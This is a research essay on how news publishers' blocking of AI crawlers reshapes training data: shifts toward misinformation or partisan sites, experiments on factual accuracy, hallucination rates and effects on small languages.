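An American court has ordered similar data sharing. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he ordered the company to give qualified competitors some of its user-interaction data and part of its search index, but not its advertising data. The remedies last six years, and Google appealed in January 2026, PPC Land reports.

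The index data consists mainly of web addresses and facts about the pages, such as when Google last crawled them, rather than the page text used for training. A competitor could use it to build a better list of sites to visit, but would still have to fetch each page with its own crawler, and sites that admit Googlebot could block it.

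## What kinds of text leave training data when sites opt out?

Accurate, politically moderate news is the text most at risk of leaving training data, because the outlets that publish it block AI crawlers far more often than partisan or misinformation sites do. These blocks are easy to count, but their effect on a training corpus is harder to establish. The main attempt to measure that effect reports percentages that are hard to reconcile.

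Blocking varies with a site's popularity and subject. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most popular sites blocked GPTBot in late summer 2025, more than twice the rate for the top million. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked it, but only 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops did. Shops are the most common kind of site in the top million, so product descriptions should make up a growing share of what crawlers are still allowed to collect.

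### Reputable news and misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?*, by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, compares 3,369 news sites it classes as reputable with 710 it classes as misinformation. The classification relies on Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. The reputable sites had high ratings for accuracy and credibility, and most were at or near the political centre. The misinformation sites had low ratings and a label such as "conspiracy-pseudoscience". The study leaves out all sites in between, including those with a mixed record.

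Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, compared with 0.77 for misinformation sites. The paper also reports that only about a quarter of reputable sites blocked more than ten, which is hard to reconcile with such a high average. Archived files show that most of the gap opened between September 2023 and May 2025, when the share of reputable sites with a block rose from 23% to nearly 60% and the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Most of the increase among reputable sites came in the first four months.

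Popularity accounts for some of this. Of the 14 misinformation sites the team could reach among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, four blocked at least one AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. But the other ten blocked none, so even very popular misinformation sites mostly stay open to AI crawlers.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is different when servers refuse crawlers directly. The team requested each site's homepage under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under another name, "anthropic-ai", the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names had a matching rule in robots.txt, so robots.txt files make misinformation sites look more open to crawlers than they are. Many of these sites may use general protection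 against bots, though the team did not investigate their reasons.

Blocking also differs among respectable publishers. *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024) found that in late 2023, newspapers' websites were more likely to block than those of broadcasters or online-only outlets. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. In the same study, 75% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, 62% blocked GPTBot and 46% blocked Google-Extended, according to Search Engine Journal.

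CCBot is also the most blocked crawler in IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news industry. Of the roughly 500 publishers it covers, 41.3% blocked CCBot and 38.1% blocked GPTBot, while about half blocked no AI crawler. In the 2025 data from *Is Misinformation More Open?*, GPTBot was still blocked more often than CCBot. If CCBot is now the most blocked crawler, developers who depend on Common Crawl lose more news than those with their own crawlers.

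### How far the balance could shift

The table uses counts from *Is Misinformation More Open?* to estimate roughly how blocking could change the mix of sources. It starts with every site that had a valid robots.txt file, then removes those that block CCBot, and finally those that block any AI crawler.

| Sites that remain | Reputable | Misinformation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites with a valid file | 3,179 | 493 | 6.4 to 1 |
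| Sites that do not block CCBot | about 1,640 | about 480 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Sites that block no AI crawler | 1,271 | 448 | 2.8 to 1 |

The last row removes 1,908 reputable sites and 45 misinformation sites, which raises the share of misinformation sites in the remainder from 13% to 26%. This is an upper bound on how far robots.txt rules could shift the balance of sites on this list. It treats a site that refuses one crawler as lost to every developer, and it assumes that all crawlers obey, all old copies vanish and nobody buys a licence. The middle row is closer to what a new developer would face if it relied on future Common Crawl releases. It is approximate because it applies the blocking rates from archived files of May 2025 (48.3% and 3.1%) to the site counts.

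The bound applies to sites, not tokens. If mostly the largest publishers opt out, the balance of tokens could shift further than the balance of sites, because a national newspaper publishes far more text than a typical conspiracy blog. The starting ratio also depends on which outlets Media Bias/Fact Check chose to rate, so it doesn't describe the web in general.

### Relying on one rater

Both *Is Misinformation More Open?* and much of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study depend on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. According to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), the site's staff review at least ten headlines and five stories before they rate an outlet's accuracy. That is a small sample for a daily newspaper. The ratings also involve human judgement and cover mainly English-language sources.

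Other raters mostly agree on which outlets are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including this one, and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. Raters who agree on rank can still disagree about where to set the cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the site Before It's News 0.42, while the rating company NewsGuard gave it 0. A different cut-off would change the 60.0% and the 9.1%, but probably not which of them is larger.

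In NewsGuard's sample, high-quality news sites were more likely to block AI crawlers than low-quality ones. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, checked the 500 news sites with the most reader engagement for rules against seven crawlers. They found blocks on 67% of 414 high-quality sites, 37% of 63 medium-quality sites and 9% of 23 low-quality sites. The 9% represents only two sites, one of them MSNBC, which few people would call a misinformation site. Removing all the blocked sites would lower the ratio of high-quality to low-quality sites from 18:1 to about 6.5:1.

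The article's headline also says that chatbots are "relying instead on low-quality sources", but the count does not show this. Brewster and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies can tell how much the chatbots use such sources. NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies, so it profits when they worry about the quality of their sources.

### Political leaning

Blocks could also alter the political balance of training data. Among the 3,668 outlets whose robots.txt files Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected, 58.0% of those rated neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The rates were 55.4% for outlets rated high for accuracy, 8.4% for mixed and 3.7% for low. The reasons can't be determined from these figures, but neutral outlets with high ratings may also be the ones with subscriptions to protect.

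The study also measures political leaning without relying on Media Bias/Fact Check. It scores about 15,200 web domains by who shared their links on Twitter, from −1 (only registered Democrats) to +1 (only registered Republicans). Among domains with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before the wave of AI blocks, domains with balanced and one-sided audiences blocked CCBot at almost the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%).

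Both measures suggest that politically centrist sites are withdrawing, but only the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings suggest that left-leaning sites are withdrawing more than right-leaning ones. A prediction that blocking will shift training data to the right therefore depends on those ratings alone.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call domains with one-sided audiences "hyperpartisan", which is misleading for some of them. The word pairs they found appearing together unusually often on these domains included "grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "student" with "Yale" on the Democratic side, and "Jesus" with "God" on the Republican side. Many of these domains are probably universities, research bodies and churches. A corpus with more of their text has a different mix of topics but is not necessarily more extreme.

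### From a robots.txt rule to a gap in a corpus

A robots.txt rule keeps a page out of a crawl only if the crawler obeys the rule and would otherwise have fetched the page. This keeps the page out of the training corpus only if the developer would have kept it and has no other copy.

Common Crawl's separate news archive shows some evidence of missing pages. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed the archive, which holds about 1.36 billion articles collected since August 2016. The monthly total peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from around mid-2023, about when news publishers began to block CCBot. Lazzaroni and colleagues warn that later months may under-represent publishers that block it. They do not claim that blocks caused the drop, because they did not compare each site's rules with its article count. The archive also finds articles through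 publishers' feeds, so a publisher that discontinued its feed would disappear too.

Reprints replace some of the missing text, as they did for the *New York Times* articles that Fan's team traced. Lin and colleagues note that low-rated sites often reproduce reports from better sources such as the Associated Press. An open site with a poor rating may therefore supply accurate text that researchers would count as misinformation if they classified text by site. Reprints help less with a newspaper's own investigations, unless other sites copy those too.

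Filtering can more than offset the effect of blocks on the ratio of reputable to misinformation pages. As a hypothetical example, suppose that every site has the same number of pages, and that a developer's filter keeps half the pages from reputable sites and a tenth of those from misinformation sites. Applied to the 1,271 reputable and 448 misinformation sites that block no AI crawler, the filter would leave a ratio of about 14 to 1, higher than the unfiltered ratio before any site opted out. Without the blocks, the same filter would have produced a ratio of 32 to 1. Real filters may do worse, since a well-written hoax can pass.

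Developers can also change how often each source appears in training, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest. Repeating the remaining reputable pages about 2.3 times would bring the ratio in the last row of the table back to 6.4 to 1. The model would then train on the same articles more often, but it would still learn nothing from the missing ones.

A licence restores the articles only for the developer that pays. That developer can even end up with more of a newspaper's articles than it had before the block, since the full archive contains more than Common Crawl ever copied. The blocks would then make the corpora of paying and non-paying developers less alike. Text can also return if a site blocks GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request, because the text may then appear in chats that OpenAI later uses for training.

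### What changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the parts of the FineWeb corpus collected in 2020 and 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with a high accuracy rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Each part has more than 170 billion tokens, so these outlets still supplied at least 440 million tokens in 2025.

The political figures are harder to interpret because the reported shares differ between passages. In one passage, "hyperpartisan right" content rises from 19.3% to 24.8% and "hyperpartisan left" content from 18.9% to 22.4%. Together, they would make up 38% of the total in 2020 and 47% in 2025. In another passage, tokens from hyperpartisan domains rise from 27.7% to 31.0% over the same years. The discussion reports relative increases of 54.6% (left) and 43.5% (right) after 2023, and a fall of 11.3% for balanced domains. If these three groups make up the whole, those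 changes imply that hyperpartisan domains started at about a fifth of the total.

Different denominators may explain part of the conflict. The larger percentages are probably shares of the text from sites with a political rating, since they would be implausibly high as shares of all web text. The two passages may also use different ratings, but the paper does not specify the denominators or the ratings. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from four pretraining corpora and judged only 4.5% to 6.2% of documents to be politically slanted. In RefinedWeb, one of the four, articles from 74 left-leaning US outlets made up 1.34% of documents, and articles from 20 right-leaning outlets made up 0.22%.

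The FineWeb figures show that the share of one-sided domains grew, but they differ on how much. They do not show that blocking caused the growth, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim it did. Common Crawl's selection of pages changes from crawl to crawl, and three of the five years passed before GPTBot existed. Yearly figures that separate sites that blocked CCBot from those that did not would be much stronger evidence.

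Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 pieces of text from each FineWeb release with the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens that scored high enough to count as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, which is evidence against a general decline in quality. But the later period begins well before the blocks, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. A high score also doesn't mean that a text is accurate, and the amount of educational text could have fallen even as its share rose. When Fan's team removed closed sites from FineWeb-Edu, the mix of topics barely changed, apart from less news and science and more personal blogs.

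### Small shares of a corpus, large shares of a topic

A source that supplies very little of a corpus can still supply much of the text on one subject. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

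Political text in training data can affect what a model writes. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, additional pretraining on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The articles probably have more effect when concentrated at the end of training than when scattered through a large corpus. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in their training data (0.88 on average), though this does not show that the data caused the models' positions. All four pretraining corpora in their study leaned the same way on these issues despite being selected by different methods, so modest changes in the mix of sources may not alter a model's overall politics.

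Obscure facts may be more exposed to opt-outs. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises a test of how well models answer short factual questions. It excludes every question whose reference page belonged to a publisher that had used the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, on the grounds that some of the answers might exist on very few websites. This removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4%. The original question writers chose which pages to cite, so some of these facts may also appear on open sites, but the proportion is far higher than the fraction of a percent that highly rated news contributes to FineWeb.

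## Do models trained without restricted data get more facts wrong?

Small models trained without text from sites that opted out do about as well on general knowledge tests as models trained with it. In the main controlled experiment, also removing text from more than a thousand news publishers made no measurable difference. Restricted medical text helped slightly. However, these tests mostly cover widely known facts, and a model is most likely to lose facts that only a few sites report.

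### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the effect of opt-outs on a model's performance the data compliance gap. They measure it by comparing a model trained on a full corpus with an otherwise identical model trained on a compliant corpus, which leaves out every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers. For example, if the full-corpus model answered 45% of questions correctly and the compliant model 43%, the gap would be 2 points. The size of the gap depends on the test, the models and the length of training.

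The team measured the gap in two ways. They trained both models from scratch, which is exact but expensive. They also took a model trained only on compliant text and added restricted text in the last phase of training, when the adjustments to its parameters become steadily smaller. This cheaper method resembles the situation of a developer that signs a licence deal late in a project.

The models were small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters. For the test from scratch, each trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu or a filtered version of it. Removing restricted pages shrank the corpus by 8%, but it still held far more text than the models needed. The compliant model therefore trained on as many tokens as the full-corpus model, with open pages replacing roughly 8 billion restricted tokens. The experiment shows how well open text substitutes for restricted text. A developer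 that has already used all the open text it can find might lose more by complying.

### Results on general knowledge

| Training corpus | Average of ten general tests | MMLU | Questions on *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Compliant version | 42.8 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Compliant version without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 27.3 |

The compliant model's small lead in the average comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5 there, compared with 52.2 for the full-corpus model and 50 for pure guessing. There is no obvious reason why removing newspapers and medical sites would help with pronouns. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Both differences could easily be noise, especially as the team trained only one model on each corpus. (The ten scores listed for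 the model without news average 42.8 rather than 42.6, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.)

Some of the tests were too hard for models of this size. Both models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing among its five answer options, so a test this hard can't show whether excluding restricted data reduced a model's knowledge.

The compliant model did noticeably worse on two of the six categories in Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual knowledge. These were structured facts, which come from tables, lists and databases, and altered claims, which people have edited to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that many of the medical and scientific pages removed from the corpus contain structured facts, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test these explanations separately.

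The weakness on altered claims is the more worrying of the two, because a model that accepts a plausible falsehood may confirm a user's mistake. The gaps on Pinocchio were less prominent in longer runs, where the team added restricted text late in training.

### The medical exception

For these late additions, the team sorted the most heavily affected sites into three groups. Nine medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the *JAMA* journals, supplied about 10 billion tokens. Ten news sites, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, supplied about 1 billion, and six mathematics and science sites supplied 1.4 billion. The table shows the results after 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the last 100 billion of which could include restricted text.

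| Text used in the last phase | PubMedQA | Health and science claims | Reuters questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant text only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 |
| With restricted news | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| With restricted medical text | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| With restricted maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 |

Adding medical text raised scores by 1.6 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical research, and by 2.4 points on Pinocchio's claims about public health and science. The other additions moved PubMedQA by only 0.2 points and the claims by at most 1.1, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The medical gains are larger, but they depend on one long run. After only 100 billion tokens in total, adding medical text had lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4 to 57.0 and raised the score on claims from 41.5 to 42.1.

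The medical group had ten times as much text as the news group, so this table does not show that medical sites matter and newspapers do not. The team added each group at its natural share of a dataset of 4.5 trillion tokens. At that rate, the last 100 billion tokens would have included about 220 million tokens of restricted medical text but only about 22 million of restricted news. Excluding 1,158 publishers from the start of training is a much stronger test of what news contributes.

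### Why removing newspapers changed so little

That removal took out another 4% of the compliant corpus's tokens. Scores did not drop even on the two Pinocchio categories where news should help most, which cover facts that change over time and political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to reprints and to other sources that report the same facts. Removing closed sites left most of the corpus's overlap with the *New York Times* intact, along with 91% of its overlap with Medical Xpress, a health news site. Much of Medical Xpress's material comes from universities and news agencies and also appears on other sites. For example, an early Associated Press report on an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan appeared on both Medical Xpress and the website of the newspaper *Hamodia*.

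Major events have even more coverage. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of what models know about recent events, uses news stories that ten outlets reported on average. If 60% of outlets blocked crawlers and each decided independently, a story reported by ten outlets would be unavailable to crawlers only 0.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a story reported by one. Real outlets often share an owner and a crawler policy, so the risk for widely reported stories is somewhat higher, but still far lower than for exclusives.

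Experiments on individual facts also suggest that models can learn from the data that remains. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact made models less likely to learn it but did not always prevent it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) suggests that this may be because a model can connect a person with an event when both appear in the same document, even if no sentence mentions both. Removing only the sentences that state a fact may therefore leave enough information for a model to learn it.

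The choice of test questions also helps explain the result. Pinocchio's questions about changing facts come from edits to Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so a model trained without any newspapers can still learn those facts. The result would probably be different for facts that only one newspaper had reported, such as the findings of a local paper's investigation into a hospital.

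### What the experiment could have missed

An average score on general questions can hide a large loss on a few of them. Suppose 5% of a test's questions depend on closed sites, and opt-outs cut a model's accuracy on those questions from 60% to 30%. The model's overall score would fall by only 1.5 points. Chance alone seems to have caused larger differences than that in Fan's results.

The questions on *New York Times* articles address this problem more directly. The team had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from articles in the full corpus. The full-corpus model scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the difference is only 14 questions and could be chance. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model showed much knowledge of the articles. In the longer runs, a model given restricted news late in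 training scored 30.1%, compared with 30.2% for one that wasn't.

OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the same questions without seeing the articles. Some of that score may reflect skill at ruling out wrong options. But a model with far more knowledge about these articles could also lose far more of it if trained without restricted data, and the paper acknowledges that larger models memorise text more readily.

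*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) supports the idea that size matters. The study tested models on 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used for training. Each model had to fill in a character's name that had been removed from a short passage. Popular books might be both more likely to be in Books3 and easier to answer questions about, so the study used differences in how well Books3 covered each publication year to isolate the effect of inclusion. Models did significantly better on books in Books3, especially less popular ones.

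Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* reports an effect of 21% to 23% for OpenAI's models, 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and no detectable effect for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. If a model of that size gains nothing measurable from having a whole book in its training data, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could easily fail to show the value of a newspaper article.

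Sag, who supports the developers' fair use defence, objects that filling in names measures memorisation and shows almost nothing about how well a model summarises or reasons. The objection is fair against the study's broad claims about "performance". It matters less for factuality, where the question is whether a model can recall a detail from a particular source. But few users need facts like a character's name in a novel, and a model can learn about a news event from many differently worded reports.

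Newer factuality tests might not reveal the gap either. *SimpleQA Verified*, for example, leaves out questions based on pages from publishers that had opted out, and a compliant model might do worse on many of those questions.

The list of opt-outs dates from January 2025 and covers only robots.txt files, so it misses sites that refused crawlers through their terms of service or servers. But the team removed these sites' old pages as well as their new ones, while most developers keep the old pages, so the experiment probably overstates the loss to an ordinary developer for older facts. It is little help for events since January 2025, because most restricted reports on them never entered the corpus.

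No one seems to have repeated the comparison with much larger models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a full-scale model whose developers applied the January 2025 opt-outs to all their older web data, which removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. But there is no known version of the model trained with the removed text included, so its scores cannot show how much the removal affected factual accuracy.

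### Newer tests with news articles

Two studies from 2026 added recent or proprietary text to existing models of up to 8 billion parameters. They provide some evidence on how models learn from news, but neither directly compares compliant and non-compliant training.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six open-weight models on FineWeb-Edu text that Common Crawl had collected after the models' original data ended. By then, many newspapers had blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The team then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions written from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after their original data ended. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1.

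Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the new training text, so the models did not need the original article to improve, which seems to support the idea that other pages fill the gaps. But five of the six models also improved, by an average of 0.028, on questions from pages published after the new text ended. They can't have learned those events from the text, but they may have become more familiar with the people and issues in the news, which would help them guess what happened next. Since a model might score higher on news questions without having learned the events, an unchanged score, like the one in Fan's experiment, doesn't prove that it has lost none of them.

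In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14.6 million Swedish articles from Bonnier News, the kind of archive that a licence might provide. The publisher employs one of the three researchers. The model's score on a general-knowledge quiz rose from 60.1 to 71.4, and its score on facts about Sweden more than doubled, from 20.6 to 42.2. On both tests, 0 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect score.

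These gains are much larger than anything in Fan's experiment, but news articles made up only 70% of the training mix, and the rest was computer code, English text and general Swedish text, including Wikipedia. In trials with a smaller model, adding the general Swedish text consistently raised quiz scores, while training on news alone lowered the average across all the team's tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on a Swedish translation of MMLU also fell, from 58.1 to 53.3. To separate the effect of the archive from the effect of extra Swedish text, the team would need to train the same model on an equal amount of open Swedish text. The result may also depend on language, since a fact about Sweden has fewer alternative sources than one about the United States. Borggren and colleagues cite a Norwegian experiment in which editorial text also improved models' general performance.

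### Facts a model has learned but cannot recall

A model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the next detail. They then asked about the same fact in different words, sometimes reversing the question. For example, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

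The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning step by step before answering. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Opt-outs could therefore hurt recall even when a fact survives in a reprint. If a corpus mentions an event three times instead of thirty, a large model may still store it but fail to produce it when a user asks. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not remove any training data and took all their facts from an encyclopedia that developers can freely use.

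### Knowing less and guessing more

How often a model states falsehoods depends on how much it knows and on whether it answers anyway when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures these separately in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, which covers subjects such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate as the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

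Results from autumn 2026 show little relationship between accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but a hallucination rate of 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but its accuracy was ten points below that of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

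The table converts the company's figures into shares of all questions. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% |

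Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than Gemini 4 Argon on this measure of knowledge, yet gives about eight times as many wrong answers. A developer that lost some training text could offset much of the effect on factuality by training its model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. If opt-outs reduced Argon's accuracy from 48% to 43% and left its hallucination rate at 4%, wrong answers would rise only from 2.1% to 2.3% of all questions. Users would mostly notice that the model declined to answer more often.

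Lost knowledge can also lead to more wrong answers. If a model answers two thirds of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest (its hallucination rate), it gets about 20% of all questions wrong. At that rate, losing the knowledge to answer another 5% of the questions would add about 3 percentage points of wrong answers. So the same opt-outs could produce many more false statements in one model than in another.

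The developers keep their training corpora secret, so these figures don't show what text they paid for or left out. The figures are not evidence that Gemini's rate is low because it trained on better text, or that OpenAI's is high because publishers blocked its crawler.

### Looking up the missing facts

A model can use search to look up facts it never learned in training. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. The developers therefore plan to rely on search for rare and recent facts, which are also the facts that opt-outs are most likely to remove from training data.

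Search only partly fixes the problem, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search well. A user may describe a rare disease without naming it, and a model that has never read about the disease may not know what to search for. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives this as one reason to keep broad factual knowledge in the model itself. A model that tends to guess might also answer from memory when it should search.

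Retrieval also works only if the system can reach a page with the answer. A publisher that blocks training crawlers can block retrieval crawlers too, or charge for both uses, as the *New York Times* does in its contract with Amazon. For a widely reported event, a developer without such a contract can usually retrieve another outlet's account, though reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to restrict AI crawlers. If only a local newspaper covers a story and it blocks both kinds of crawler, a developer that obeys the block may have to buy access before its model can answer questions about that story.

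## What happens to smaller languages and poorer regions?

When a news site in a small language blocks AI crawlers, developers lose a much larger share of the available text in that language than they do when an English site blocks them, and they can find fewer reprints elsewhere. The best direct evidence comes from Norway, where adding publishers' books and newspapers improved a model trained from scratch by about 7% but barely helped one that started from an existing model. So far, news sites in Brazil and South Africa block AI crawlers far less often than leading American and British ones. Many publishers there complain instead that AI companies use their work without paying.

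### How little text there is

The table shows how unevenly Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl covered ten languages. The figures come from a list that Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) compiled for *M-GATE*, a test of how well models handle grammar and translation in 30 languages.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
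| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

The number of speakers explains little of this. If the August 2026 crawl of 2.14 billion pages had the same language shares, it would contain about two pages for every Icelandic speaker but only one for every 80 Tamil speakers. The true gap may be smaller, since the language detector probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

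By the same estimate, the crawl would hold about 64,000 pages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and 880 million in English. A Kinyarwanda newspaper with 10,000 pages in the crawl would supply 16% of the pages in its language, while an English newspaper of the same size would supply 0.001%.

Smaller languages also have fewer sites that repeat the same news. Removing news publishers from the training data made little difference in Fan's English experiment, probably because so many other sites carried the same facts. Lazzaroni and colleagues studied five languages with very little text in Common Crawl's news archive, and in some months found articles from only one publisher or none. A model can still learn facts about Rwanda from English or French pages, but only if someone has written about them in those languages.

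Models do worse in languages with less web text. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into each language and back, then compared the result with the original. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. On a logarithmic scale, losing the same percentage of pages matters equally in any language, so losing 10,000 Kinyarwanda pages, or 16% of the total, would compare with losing about 137 million English pages. The correlation doesn't show that the amount of text causes the gap, since developers also put more work into widely used languages. Burkert and colleagues also found that the gap is narrowing with successive models.

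Opt-outs did not cause most of the scarcity. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its statistics show that African country domains, such as Kenya's .ke, supplied 0.48% of pages in 2019, well before publishers began to block AI crawlers, and 0.61% in 2026, when European domains supplied 29.7%. These figures leave out .com and .net sites, which make up 45% of pages and could be based anywhere.

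The same statistics are a poor guide to closure because Common Crawl's choices affect them so much. The share from Brazil's .br domain fell from 1.05% in 2022 to 0.49% in 2023, then rose to 1.41% in 2024. The shares from British and Australian domains also fell and then rose. Sites are unlikely to have closed and reopened on that scale, so Common Crawl more likely changed which pages it selected.

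Ready-made datasets favour English even more than raw Common Crawl data does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 57.4% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face's public hub, compared with 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers. Spanish accounts for 0.2%, though multilingual datasets, which make up another 35%, probably contain more Spanish.

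The Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind *Consent in Crisis*, audited the origins of nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. It found that the number of languages and countries represented had grown, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Most of the added data evidently came from languages and regions that were already well represented.

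### Languages that depend on a few broadcasters

State-owned and publicly funded media supply a substantial part of the web text in some small languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from these outlets. They used a database that rates each outlet's editorial independence, so the count includes both the BBC and Russia's RT.

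These state-media outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 7.8% of the Belarusian, 7.0% of the Hausa and 6.8% of the Māori. Government-controlled outlets supplied 60% of the state-media pages in Belarusian, while independent public broadcasters supplied all of those in Māori.

Decisions made abroad can affect these languages. Nearly all the state-media pages in Hausa, a major West African language, came from independent outlets. The BBC, which has a Hausa service, was among the restricted news sites in Fan's experiment. If that service supplies many of the Hausa pages, a BBC policy set in London could close a noticeable part of the Hausa web to AI developers.

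Independent broadcasters have already largely withdrawn from English crawls. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of English state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60% to 93%. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less, which Li and colleagues attribute to opt-outs. These figures use the 2025 ratings for every year. With the 2022 ratings, the 2025 share is 82%.

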